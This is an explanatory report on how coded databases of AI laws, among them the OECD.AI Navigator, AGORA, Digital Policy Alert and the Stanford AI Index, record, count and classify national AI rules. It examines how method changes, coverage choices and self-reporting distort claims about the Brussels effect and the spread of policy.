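# Measuring the global spread of AI rules with coded policy databases

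## What the databases record and what the spread of rules means

Since the late 2010s, governments have written a growing number of rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and several organisations record them in public coded policy databases, or trackers. Each entry covers one law, decree, guideline or strategy and uses a fixed set of codes to record its country and date, whether it is binding, which harms or industries it concerns, and what kind of duty it creates. Researchers, journalists and forecasters use trackers to look up what a country has done about AI. They also use them to argue that AI rules around the world are becoming more similar, that other countries are copying EU law, or that governments are competing to regulate less. These broader claims are harder to support because they concern how similar many laws are and why, while each entry describes only one text.

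A *document* is one legal or policy text, and a *provision* is a single duty, power or prohibition within it. A long statute can contain a hundred provisions, while a strategy paper can contain none. A *policy instrument* is the type of tool a document uses, such as a ban, a disclosure duty, a subsidy or a voluntary code. *Binding force* is separate from the type of instrument, because the same disclosure duty may appear in an enforceable statute, in guidance that firms can ignore, or in a bill that never passes. Coders follow a *codebook*, which contains the scheme's written definitions and rules, but two people using the same codebook can still read a text differently. *Coder agreement* is the degree to which independent coders give the same text the same codes, usually corrected for matches expected by chance.

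### From a statute to a headline

On 28 May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed a law to promote AI research, development and use, often called the AI Promotion Act. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the act sets out responsibilities for national and local government, research institutions and businesses, requires a national AI Basic Plan, and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister. It contains no fines. Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* notes that Japan's approach gives priority to voluntary cooperation.

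The AI Index publishes a count of AI-related laws in the G20 group of large economies, using data from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker based in Switzerland. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the series, describes the procedure. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", AI models analyse the texts, and people check the results by hand. The count includes only enacted laws. Japan's act is counted because it is law and Japan belongs to the G20. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 puts far more duties on companies than Japan's does, but it is not counted because Vietnam is not a G20 member.

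Digital Policy Alert codes each entry by whether the policy is binding, whether it has been implemented, which policy instrument it uses, and which economic activity it targets. The AI Index drops almost all of this detail when it charts the entries by country and year. Japan's act counts as one of nine or ten Japanese laws for 2016–2025, compared with 25 for the United States and 17 for South Korea. The American Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, also counts as one. Stanford HAI cautions that the number of laws does not measure their significance, and that a large bill with many AI provisions still counts once.

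The law firm Burges Salmon summarised the count under the heading "Legislative activity is growing — but diverging" and reported that Japan, Italy and South Korea had each passed a dedicated national AI law in 2025. The count supports "growing", but "diverging" needs other evidence, such as the firm's report that US state legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025 while federal policy turned toward deregulation. Japan's act mostly organises the government's own support for the technology rather than imposing new controls on AI companies.

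### The main trackers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, runs the OECD.AI Policy Navigator. According to OECD (2025), it covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Official national contact points and OECD experts update the entries, and each entry shows who submitted it and when. The Navigator includes laws, strategies and public programmes, which users can filter by features such as country and type of policy instrument. Because governments report their own policies, a missing entry may mean that a country has no policy or only that its official has not submitted one.

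AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The observatory's *Documentation* says that a document must "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI to be included. Federal guidance on how the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to racially discriminatory AI would therefore qualify, but the act itself does not. AGORA is meant to include every US federal law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020. Staff collect documents from other countries ad hoc, and the collection leans toward American texts.

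AGORA's screeners archive each text and cut it into segments, often along its own sections. They split large mixed laws, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, into several AGORA documents, so one statute can produce many entries where the AI Index would count one. A language model drafts summaries. A human annotator then reads the text with the codebook and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes fall into five domains: risk factors (such as bias or insecurity), harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the sectors where people use the AI. A second annotator, the validator, reviews the whole document and settles disagreements with the first. Annotators mark each code only as present or absent, so a law with one sentence on disclosure gets the same document-level mark as a law with a chapter on it. The status "enacted" also covers laws that have yet to take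 effect.

Digital Policy Alert began in April 2021 (University of Zurich, *Digital Policy Alert*). It is run by the St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss organisation that also monitors trade policy and was founded by Evenett, with Fritz as chief executive (Evenett and Fritz 2021). It covers AI along with many other subjects, including data governance, content moderation, competition and taxation. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini 2025) describes coverage of more than 50 markets and a taxonomy that classifies each change by the authority that acts and by its substance. The tracker follows each policy from first draft to adoption or revocation, so it has two units, the policy change and the events that advance it. A 2026 snapshot of Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* showed 37 events advancing 29 changes, so counting events gives a higher figure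 than counting changes.

The Stanford AI Index takes its international figures from Digital Policy Alert and counts only enacted laws in G20 countries. Its 2026 edition used a new method, so its numbers do not form a continuous series with those of the 2025 edition. The chart of totals by country has no bar for the EU, so the AI Act is not counted in any country's total. Stanford HAI also maps national AI strategies with data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, and asks readers to treat that map as a record of intent, not implementation.

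The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, was last updated in January 2026. It describes 29 jurisdictions, including Vietnam but not Kazakhstan or Italy, under four headings: specific AI laws or policies, relevant authorities, other relevant laws, and wider context. The tracker is written in prose without codes, so it is not strictly a coded policy database, though people draw the same kinds of conclusions from it. In the tracker, Simpson (2026) presents the 2024 EU law as a high-water mark and reports a later trend to temper limits on AI "in the name of competition and innovation".

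### The EU AI Act and other general AI statutes

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and attaches duties to each level. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) calls it the first binding worldwide "horizontal" regulation on AI, meaning that it applies across industries. The Act bans some uses outright, including certain kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, providers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks and data quality, keep records and technical documentation, and build systems that are transparent, accurate, robust, secure against cyberattack and open to human oversight. Other systems, such as chatbots, carry only disclosure duties, and providers of general-purpose models have duties of their own. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.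 Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The original final article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product law. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. As of December 2026, the bans, the general-purpose model rules and the disclosure duties apply, but the high-risk requirements do not.

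A general AI statute is a law about AI in general, not one use of it such as facial recognition or deepfakes. The dates below refer to signature, promulgation or official publication.

- 13 June 2024, European Union: the AI Act. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gives 12 July 2024 as the day of publication.
- 21 January 2025, South Korea: a framework act on AI development and public trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, so a count by date of passage places it in a different year.
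- 4 June 2025, Japan: Act No. 53 of 2025, the promotion act already described.
- 25 September 2025, Italy: Law No. 132/2025, published in the Official Gazette eight days after parliament passed it. It sets up a national framework alongside the EU Act.
- 17 November 2025, Kazakhstan: Law No. 230-VIII, whose text appears in the national legal database as Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It came into force on 18 January 2026.
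- 10 December 2025, Vietnam: Law No. 134/2025/QH15, in force since 1 March 2026. The government's portal carries a full translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance until September 2027.

The list omits Peru's Law No. 31814 of July 2023, a short text on promoting AI that predates the EU Act, and the AI basic act that Taiwan's legislature passed in December 2025. Five of the six statutes above are dated 2025, all within eighteen months of the EU's signature, but the timing alone does not show that the EU prompted them.

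### Convergence, diffusion and the Brussels effect

*Convergence* is growing similarity of policies across jurisdictions over time, whatever its cause. *Diffusion* is the process in which one jurisdiction's choice changes the probability that another makes the same choice. A tracker with reliable codes could in principle measure convergence by comparing the same set of countries at two dates. Diffusion is harder to measure because it is causal. If the EU Act diffused to Vietnam, then Vietnam was more likely to adopt such a law than it would have been if the EU had done nothing and everything else had stayed the same. Trackers record only what happened, so anyone who claims diffusion has to estimate how likely Vietnam would have been to adopt the law without the EU Act.

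The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase, mainly to describe what companies do. In this *de facto* form, a firm that must change its product for the EU market may find it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expect this where the EU market is large, its rules are strict and competently drafted, customers will not abandon the compliant product, and keeping two versions is expensive. In the *de jure* form, foreign legislatures adopt EU-like law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, divides the *de jure* form into foreign laws that emulate the EU's, EU standards that enter national law through international agreements, and EU law that binds foreign companies directly because their actions have effects in the EU. Databases of public documents can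 record foreign statutes, but not a company's decision to sell one version of its software worldwide.

*Regulatory competition* means that governments adjust the strictness of their rules in response to rivals, to attract or keep firms and investment. A government may tighten its rules to keep pace with a large market, although people often associate competition with loosening them. It is one of the four mechanisms political scientists usually use to explain diffusion, along with learning, emulation and coercion.

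A government learns when it looks at how a rule has worked elsewhere and revises its view of what the rule would do at home. The second recital of the Digital Omnibus, part of its explanatory preamble, reports that technical standards for high-risk systems came late and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. A ministry abroad that read this and delayed its own product checks until standards existed would be learning from the EU. Its law would also end up less like the Act of 2024, so diffusion can even make laws less alike.

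Competition works through markets. A US executive order of December 2025 sought to curb state AI laws to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance", and a government that loosened its own rules for fear of losing AI firms to the United States would be responding to competition. In the other direction, Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to adopt compatible rules for high-risk systems, because incompatible ones would hinder that trade. The EU's own postponement is a doubtful example of competition. One recital attributes the delay to late standards and unready national authorities, which are internal problems, although another gives competitiveness as a reason to provide product makers with better standards.

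A government emulates when it adopts a model because respected governments have it, or because the model has come to define what a modern AI law looks like. Vietnam's law is the most obvious candidate. Like the EU AI Act, it uses the terms "providers" and "deployers", defines a class of high-risk systems, and requires conformity assessment before those systems go into service and machine-readable marking of synthetic media. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes much of the law's conceptual framework as lifted from the EU Act, while Baker McKenzie (2026) finds similar terms but many discrepancies. The shared vocabulary is fair evidence that the drafters had read the EU text, but it doesn't establish their motive. They may have judged the EU scheme the best available, which would be learning rather than emulation, or wanted easier access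 to the EU market.

Coercion covers pressure from a stronger party, such as conditions on trade, aid or membership. Siegmann and Anderljung describe one such channel, in which the EU uses trade rules to reward governments that adopt EU-like law. Within the EU, the compulsion is legal: the AI Act binds Malta directly, and Stanford HAI reports that Malta has updated its national AI strategy to align with it. A tracker with separate entries for the Act, Malta's strategy and Italy's statute shows three European texts, though neither Malta nor Italy was free to depart from the Act.

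Rules on AI-generated sexual images show how convergence can arise without any of these mechanisms. The British government announced in February 2025 that it would criminalise AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. The United States enacted the Take It Down Act that May, California extended its law on nonconsensual deepfakes in October, and the EU adopted its ban in July 2026. A database that codes these rules by topic would show convergence within eighteen months. But cheap image generators had reached all of these places at about the same time, and the EU recital on the ban gives the spread of "nudification" applications as the reason for it. This is a *common exposure*, a shared cause that moves many jurisdictions at once and so looks like diffusion. Some borrowing may have happened too, but the dates would look much the same without it. The rules are also less alike than a shared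 topic code suggests, since the American act punishes distribution and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours, while the EU ban applies to those who market or use the tools.

Stanford HAI's AI Index draws the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern in its chart of data localisation measures, which require companies to keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. The number of measures rose in nearly every region after 2000, most steeply from about 2016. By 2024 the chart showed 77 measures for East Asia and the Pacific, 71 for sub-Saharan Africa, and 66 for Europe and Central Asia. The AI Index links the rise to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and to a "Brussels Effect" that followed. But governments worried about foreign surveillance or dependence on American cloud companies had reasons to adopt such measures whatever the EU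 did, and cumulative totals cannot separate those reasons from the EU's example.

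## Counting AI laws

Claims that AI laws are spreading usually rest on counts, which depend on what the counter treats as an AI law, where they look for one and how they date it. Stanford's AI Index offers a test of how much these decisions matter, because its method changed between two editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the legislative websites of 114 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for the words "artificial intelligence" in the local language. It found 204 laws from 2016 to 2024, and 39 countries had at least one. The 2026 edition used Digital Policy Alert's data instead, covered only the G20 and extended the period to 2025.

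### The same countries in two editions

The 2025 edition charts the 15 countries with the most AI laws. Six of them, including Portugal with 20 laws, Belgium with 18 and Spain with 11, are not G20 members in their own right and do not appear in the 2026 edition. The other nine appear in both editions.

| Country | 2025 edition: laws of 2016–24 | 2026 edition: laws of 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
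| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Sum | 101 | 88 |

A running total for a longer period should be at least as high as the earlier total unless a parliament has repealed a law, but five of the nine totals fell. The gap is widest for Russia, where the older method yielded seven laws in 2024 alone, more than the newer method yielded for the whole decade. The American total fell by only two, from 27 to 25, but the new total includes the Take It Down Act of 2025, so at most 24 of its laws can date from 2016–24, the period covered by the older total.

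A rank correlation compares the order of the countries and ignores the size of the totals. It equals 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list reverses the other. For these nine countries, with tied countries sharing an average rank, it is about 0.47. Most of the disagreement comes from Russia, which drops from second place to a tie for seventh, and Japan, which climbs from a tie for seventh to a tie for third. Removing Russia alone raises the correlation to about 0.70. Comparing all G20 members would probably raise it too, because countries such as Argentina and India have low totals in both editions.

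The older method counted any law that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", had been passed by a national legislature and had not been repealed. The newer method, which Stanford HAI describes in an appendix, uses an automated system at Digital Policy Alert. A browser agent, an AI program that operates web pages by itself, searches a fixed list of legislative websites for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm" and related terms in the local language, and collects pages that look like legislation. Google's Gemini model then assesses each text's relevance to AI and its document type, and the system discards texts below a relevance threshold. Next, a language model extracts details from the remaining texts, such as sectors, policy objectives, legal status and the bill number, which helps to remove duplicates. Finally, the model copies out the passages that support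 each classification.

Stanford staff then checked every law on the resulting list by hand. This check can remove laws that do not belong, but it cannot recover laws that the agent missed or Gemini rejected. The new search terms should add laws and the relevance filter should remove them, which could explain why Japan's count rose and Russia's fell. This explanation is a guess, because the charts show only totals, not which laws were added or removed.

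The AI Index also counts laws passed by American states, and it used the same keyword search for these in both editions. The state totals on its map add up to 265 in the 2025 edition and 416 in the 2026 edition, and no state's total fell. The difference of 151 nearly matches the 150 state laws that Stanford HAI reports for 2025. The state figures are consistent across editions because the method stayed the same, so the break in the national figures comes from the change of method and source.

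Unlike this automated system, Digital Policy Alert's main database, the Activity Tracker, relies on what Fritz and Giardini describe as a combination of human work and technology. Every entry is based on official sources and goes through a two-step review, and the database includes regulations, guidance and enforcement actions as well as laws. A researcher who takes "Digital Policy Alert data" from the AI Index therefore gets a much narrower set of documents than one who downloads the Activity Tracker.

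### A forecast question with two answers

The AI Index counted 25 AI laws passed by the United States by the end of 2025, two fewer than its previous total of 27. If a forecasting site had asked in mid-2025 what the new total would be, a careful forecaster would have started from 27, noted that Congress had passed four such laws in 2024, and put nearly all the probability on 28 or more.

A question on whether Russia would still be ahead of Japan would have looked even safer, since Russia led by 20 laws to 4, but the 2026 edition has Japan ahead by 10 to 5. A third question might have asked whether countries would pass more AI laws in 2025 than the 40 that Stanford HAI reported for 2024. The nearest figure in the new edition is 11, but it covers only the G20, so whoever settled the question would have to either answer a misleading "no" or cancel it. In each case, the forecaster could have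 correctly predicted what parliaments would do and still lost because Stanford changed its method.

The 2026 edition has a footnote on the new method. The 2025 edition had a similar warning because the compilers had lost access to some countries' legislative databases and dropped those countries from the sample. Its figures therefore also differed from those in earlier reports. A question writer can reduce the risk by specifying the method and the list of countries in the question, or by asking about one document, such as whether Brazil's president will sign a general AI statute by a given date.

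Our World in Data's copy of the new series has a smaller problem with dates. Its title is "as of 2025" and its stated coverage is 2016 to 2025, but the data file assigns every value to 2024. A researcher who merges the file with other data by year would date 2025 laws a year too early.

### Laws that only mention AI

A keyword search finds every law that contains the keyword, whatever the law is about. Stanford HAI's five examples of national AI laws from 2024 include a French act of October 2021 on access to cultural works. The act merges two regulators into a new one, Arcom, and strengthens measures against online piracy. It mentions AI as a tool that Arcom may use to detect copyright infringement. A 2024 amendment added the reference to AI, so Stanford HAI counted the act as an AI law from that year.

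The state count has similar entries. A Massachusetts act of 2024 provides $1.26 billion for information technology, cybersecurity and broadband, of which $25 million, about 2 per cent, goes to bringing AI and machine learning into state government. A New York act on social media companies' terms of service is also among the examples, though nothing in Stanford HAI's summary of it concerns AI. It may have come from a tracker run by the firm MultiState. The compilers included laws from that tracker even when the text lacked the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2026 edition is inconsistent on this point, because a footnote restricts the state count to laws that contain the phrase, while the appendix still describes adding MultiState's laws without it.

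Large mixed acts distort the count in the opposite direction. The annual US defence authorisation act combines many smaller bills that members of Congress first proposed separately, but the AI Index counts it once. Because each act scores one point, the French piracy law counts as much as a defence act with a dozen AI sections. A law that loosens controls on AI counts the same as one that tightens them.

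Keyword searches can also miss older laws that use different terms. For example, a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a 2016 statute that refers only to "automated decisions", but would count a 2024 statute that copies its rules and calls the same software AI. Some of the growth since 2016 therefore likely reflects wider use of the term. The newer method's wider list of search terms should reduce this error.

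### Amendments, decrees and one regulation for 27 countries

Four of the five national examples for 2024, those from Austria, Latvia, Russia and France, either amend other laws or were themselves amended. Austria amended two acts on communications regulation to set up an AI advisory centre with €700,000 a year in funding. Latvia amended its law on election campaigns to require disclosure of AI-generated content in paid campaign material. Russia used a single act to amend its personal data law and an earlier law on an AI experiment in Moscow, and the compilers list it as one law.

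A parliament that legislates by frequent small amendments can therefore score higher than one that writes a single long statute. The older method also counted a law in the year when AI entered its text and removed a repealed law from every year. A country's 2019 law could disappear from the chart because its parliament replaced it in 2024. This is a sensible way to list the laws now in force, but a poor way to record which countries adopted which laws and when.

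The fifth example is a Belgian royal decree that creates a committee to advise the government on AI. The counting rules admit only laws passed by a legislature, but the Belgian government issues royal decrees without a vote in parliament. If other decrees were also counted, that would help explain why Belgium, with 18 laws, ranked above South Korea and Italy.

The same counting rule has a much larger effect on China's total. In March 2025 Chinese regulators issued final rules that require companies to label AI-generated content. Stanford HAI lists them among the year's major AI policy events. The rules bind companies as a statute would, but they do not count as legislation because regulators issued them. China's ten-year total is one. The count measures how much a country uses its parliament to govern AI, not how much it governs AI overall.

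Only the United States has a separate chart for this kind of rule. Stanford HAI searched the Federal Register, the official journal of the US government, and found 58 AI-related regulations for 2025, of which 28 came from the Executive Office of the President. The count includes a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models that the Trump administration rescinded in May. No chart includes China's labelling rules, which took effect that year.

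Even a count of parliamentary debates depends on how often each parliament sits and what it publishes. For the 2025 edition, the compilers searched the proceedings of 75 parliaments for mentions of AI and counted each session once, however often members mentioned it. They found 1,889 mentions in 2024, up 21.3 per cent from 1,557 in 2023. A parliament that sits more often has more chances to add to the total. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and does not publish full proceedings, so the compilers searched only the premier's report on the work of the government.

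The EU AI Act adds nothing to the count. The older method left out laws made above the national level, and the newer data leave out the EU, although it is a G20 member. Our World in Data's copy of the newer data has entries for 18 countries and none for the EU, the African Union or Indonesia. The Act would add one if the EU had its own entry, or 27 if it were counted once for each member state, since it binds all of them directly. In that case, France, Germany and Italy would each gain a law in the G20 table.

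Each choice misleads. If the Act counts as zero, the figures include European AI law only through national acts such as Italy's Law No. 132/2025. As more member states pass laws to carry out the Act, a map would show AI legislation spreading across Europe country by country, although all of it follows from one EU decision. If the Act counts as 27, a chart shows one law as 27 adoptions on the same day. Digital Policy Alert faces the same problem with the United Nations. Its Activity Tracker has one entry for the August 2025 General Assembly resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI, although the Assembly has 193 member states.

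### Three counting rules, three curves

An invented example shows how these choices affect an adoption curve over time. Countries A, B and C belong to a union whose regulations bind its members directly, while countries D, E and F are independent. Together they produce six documents in five years.

- 2021: D's parliament amends its copyright statute and mentions AI once.
- 2022: E's internet regulator issues binding rules for chatbots. F's parliament passes a budget act with one clause that funds AI research.
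- 2023: A's parliament passes a data statute that mentions AI.
- 2024: The union adopts a regulation on AI, which binds A, B and C.
- 2025: D's parliament passes a general AI statute.

The table gives the running total of jurisdictions that "have an AI law" under each rule.

| Rule | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword: national statutes that mention AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
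| Dedicated: statutes and union regulations mainly about AI, union counts as one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Binding: any binding text mainly about AI, each member state counts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The three counting rules give different but correct descriptions of the same six documents. Under the keyword rule, AI laws spread steadily and stopped spreading before the union acted, so an analyst could conclude that the union was a latecomer. Under the dedicated rule, the union went first and one country followed, which looks like a modest Brussels effect. Under the binding rule, E's regulator moved first and adoptions surged in 2024, but three of the five adoptions came from a single vote.

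The best counting rule depends on the question. A study of where companies face legal duties needs the binding rule. A study of decisions to copy a foreign law should count the union's vote as one decision and put the member states' later implementing laws in a separate category. The keyword rule suits a study of how often legislators write about AI. A total made under one rule can mislead if a writer uses it to answer a question that needs another.

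### More countries under watch

A tracker's count of AI laws also rises when its staff add countries, even if governments are no more active than before. Suppose one country in ten passes an AI law each year. A tracker that covers 20 countries will record two laws a year, and if it expands to 50 it will record five. Its chart will show countries passing laws two and a half times as fast, although the chance that any given country passes one has not changed.

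The University of Zurich, in an early description of Digital Policy Alert, put its total at more than 3,800 policy changes since its launch, and the total is now above 16,000. Governments have certainly made more digital policy since then, but the project has also widened its search. Fritz and Giardini report that in February 2025 it extended coverage to Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda. In late 2026 it listed the close of a Bank of Ghana consultation on a draft credit risk directive among upcoming events. A chart of active jurisdictions that starts in 2021 would show Ghana and the seven other African countries joining around 2025. Unless staff went back and entered older laws, that date reflects when the project decided to start tracking Ghana.

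An analyst can guard against this by using a fixed set of countries that the tracker has covered from the start, and by dating each law by its adoption rather than its entry into the database. Dividing the number of laws by the number of countries covered also helps. The 2025 edition of the AI Index found no AI law in 75 of 114 countries, but a search can miss laws, and few trackers record when they have confirmed that a country has none.

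### Governments reporting on themselves

The OECD's database depends on an online survey that the organisation has sent to governments since 2019. Each participating country appoints one or more national contact points to fill it in. Under OECD guidance updated in February 2023, these officials assign each entry at least one of 25 policy instruments, choosing the closest if none fits exactly. The instruments fall into four groups: governance, financial support, AI enablers and other incentives, and guidance and regulation.

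Several other instructions loosen the categories further. A government that is only planning a national AI strategy should choose the same label as one that has launched its strategy. Officials may include a data protection law or a quantum computing programme if it mentions AI or a related field. They may leave a mandatory question blank if they cannot answer it, and they may edit their country's past answers. They also have an incentive to list a policy instrument because, according to the guidance, entries without one are less likely to appear in searches. These rules are reasonable for a directory meant to help governments find one another's programmes, but they mean that two officials could describe the same policy differently.

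In *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Aaronson, a trade and data governance scholar at George Washington University, checked the database against national sources. She used the entries as of 25 August 2022, when 61 countries and the EU had reported. Of the 814 entries, 30 were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. She sorted these into her own categories because she found the OECD's types overlapping and not always clearly defined. Strategies were the largest group, with 174 entries, followed by funded programmes, with 134. Only 56 entries, about 7 per cent, were regulations or legislation. A chart of all entries would therefore mostly show plans and spending, with law as a small part.

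Governments had marked 48 of the 780 entries as evaluated, meaning that someone had assessed whether the programme worked. The database had no link to an evaluation for 27 of them. Of the other 21, four linked to a completed evaluation, about half of one per cent of all entries. The remaining links led to eight reports that were not evaluations, three evaluations still in progress, three error pages, two government sites without the document, and one Japanese document that Aaronson could not translate.

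Even these four evaluations provide little information about AI policy. One assessed Canada's national AI strategy. The others covered Genome Canada, which funds genomics research; Denmark's general innovation fund; and the Norwegian data protection authority, whose evaluation dates from 2011.

Aaronson also found gaps between the entries and what governments reported on their own websites. Some links did not work, and she found no evidence that some measures, such as public consultations, had happened. They may still have happened, since a search can miss evidence, particularly on a website in another language. But the start dates alone would mislead anyone who used the database to trace the spread of AI policy. Italy listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969, Belgium a microelectronics institute from 1984, and Australia a research funding scheme from 1991. Going by start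 dates, Italy would have had the first AI policy, 15 years before any other country.

How much each government reported varied for reasons that had little to do with AI. Turkey and Colombia were among the ten governments with the most entries, although Aaronson notes that, unlike most of the others, they are not leading producers of AI research and services. Russia had accepted the OECD's AI Principles through the G20 but had reported nothing. It has 20 AI laws in the 2025 AI Index, 5 in the 2026 AI Index and none in the OECD's entries of August 2022.

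The listings of international cooperation had similar gaps. Only Chile listed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which New Zealand and Singapore had also signed, and only Argentina and Egypt listed their part in UNESCO's work on an agreement about AI ethics.

OECD staff told Aaronson that it might be too early to evaluate most of the initiatives, which had started in 2019 and 2020. They also said that contact points may not know everything other ministries are doing, and that some choose to report everything while others report less. Aaronson accepted the second explanation but did not accept the first as a full excuse, because some of the listed programmes were decades old.

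Her figures describe the database in August 2022, and it has changed since. OECD experts now update entries alongside the contact points, and each entry is dated so that users can spot stale information. Armenia, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Uganda, Ukraine and Uzbekistan joined soon after Aaronson's cut-off date, raising the number of participants from 62 to the 69 in the February 2023 guidance. The total had passed 80 by 2025. These changes improve the directory, but its growth adds the coverage problem to the reporting problem, because a chart of countries "with AI policies" in the database would count the seven new participants as new adopters within half a year.

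### How reporting can look like influence

Uneven reporting matters most for claims that the OECD spreads AI policy. Such claims are plausible because OECD members and five other countries adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, the G20 endorsed them a month later, and from June 2020 an expert group discussed national policies at about ten meetings. If members then adopted AI policies earlier and more often than other countries, most researchers would attribute the difference to the OECD's influence.

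The database could show that pattern without any influence. Suppose that 20 of 40 OECD members and 20 of 40 other countries have a national AI strategy. Members have experienced contact points who know the survey, so they report 18 of their 20 strategies. The other countries have fewer staff for this work, and some have appointed nobody, so they report 10 of their 20. In the database, members would appear nearly twice as likely to have a strategy. A statistical model that included OECD membership would estimate a large effect for it. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the error, which always runs in the same direction.

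Timing can mislead in the same way. If officials update their entries after OECD meetings, new entries will cluster after meetings, as they would if governments had learned from one another there. OECD staff told Aaronson that most initiatives began in 2019 and 2020, which is when the Principles appeared, but also when the survey began and the website opened. Officials filling in a first survey are likely to list whatever their governments have recently launched. The peak could reflect the Principles, a general rush of interest in AI or the date of the survey, and the entries alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

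The form also affects what the policies appear to be about. The OECD asks officials which of its AI Principles each initiative addresses. This encourages them to match every policy to a Principle, even if the policy's drafters never had the Principles in mind. When Aaronson looked, the OECD listed 170 initiatives under its value-based principles for trustworthy AI. She found 41 entries with words such as "trustworthy", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title. A policy can protect people without having any of these words in its title, so the true number may be well above 41. Still, a researcher who used the OECD's headings to show that national policies had converged on its Principles would partly be measuring the effect of the form's question.

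To test this fairly, a researcher could search the official gazettes of members and non-members with equal effort instead of relying on the database, date each policy by its adoption, and check whether members still adopted policies first. If they did not, their lead in the database would have come from differences in reporting.

The OECD's newer work could make the two harder to tell apart. In its *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, a government fills in a questionnaire about its existing policies and priorities, and an AI module then suggests relevant policy examples. If a ministry adopted a rule because the module suggested it, that would be diffusion through the OECD, but the rule's database entry could look the same as that of a rule another ministry had planned for years.

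## Do human coders agree on how to classify an AI law?

A claim that a duty is spreading, such as the duty to label AI-generated content, depends on which laws a tracker includes and on someone's reading of whether each law contains that duty. Trackers can classify the same law differently because their categories don't match, and two people can disagree even when they use the same categories. South Korea's AI Basic Act of January 2025 raises both problems.

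### One Korean law in three schemes

South Korea's AI framework act is hard to put under a single heading. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes South Korea as the first country to combine a national strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one statute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists duties on "high-impact" AI in sectors such as healthcare and energy, compulsory labels for some AI-generated content, and public support for AI data centres. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, published the English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, and also points to incentives for foreign AI experts and a duty on foreign AI companies to appoint a Korean representative. The act's definition of high-impact AI names ten areas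 of use, from drinking water to student assessment, and lets the government add more by presidential decree.

An OECD analyst added the entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July 2026 and gave the whole act one type, "Other AI policy initiatives, programmes and projects", with 2026 as the start year. The analyst's summary covers the duties on companies, but no coded field marks the act as binding law. Some OECD entries do have such a field. For example, the entry for the *OECD AI Index* (2025), a project to measure how trustworthy countries' AI policies are, is coded "Non-binding". A researcher who kept only entries coded as regulation would drop the Basic Act, although it is one of the few general AI statutes in the world.

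Digital Policy Alert divides South Korea's AI act by what its provisions do and gives each part its own entry. It codes *Design requirements in Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence* under the policy instrument "design requirement", the disclosure and labelling duties as a "user/subject right" within consumer protection, and the new public bodies as "Artificial Intelligence authority governance". The decree that fills in the act's details also has its own entry. One legislative project therefore appears at least four times, and a count of entries would make South Korea look more active than a country whose law has a single purpose.

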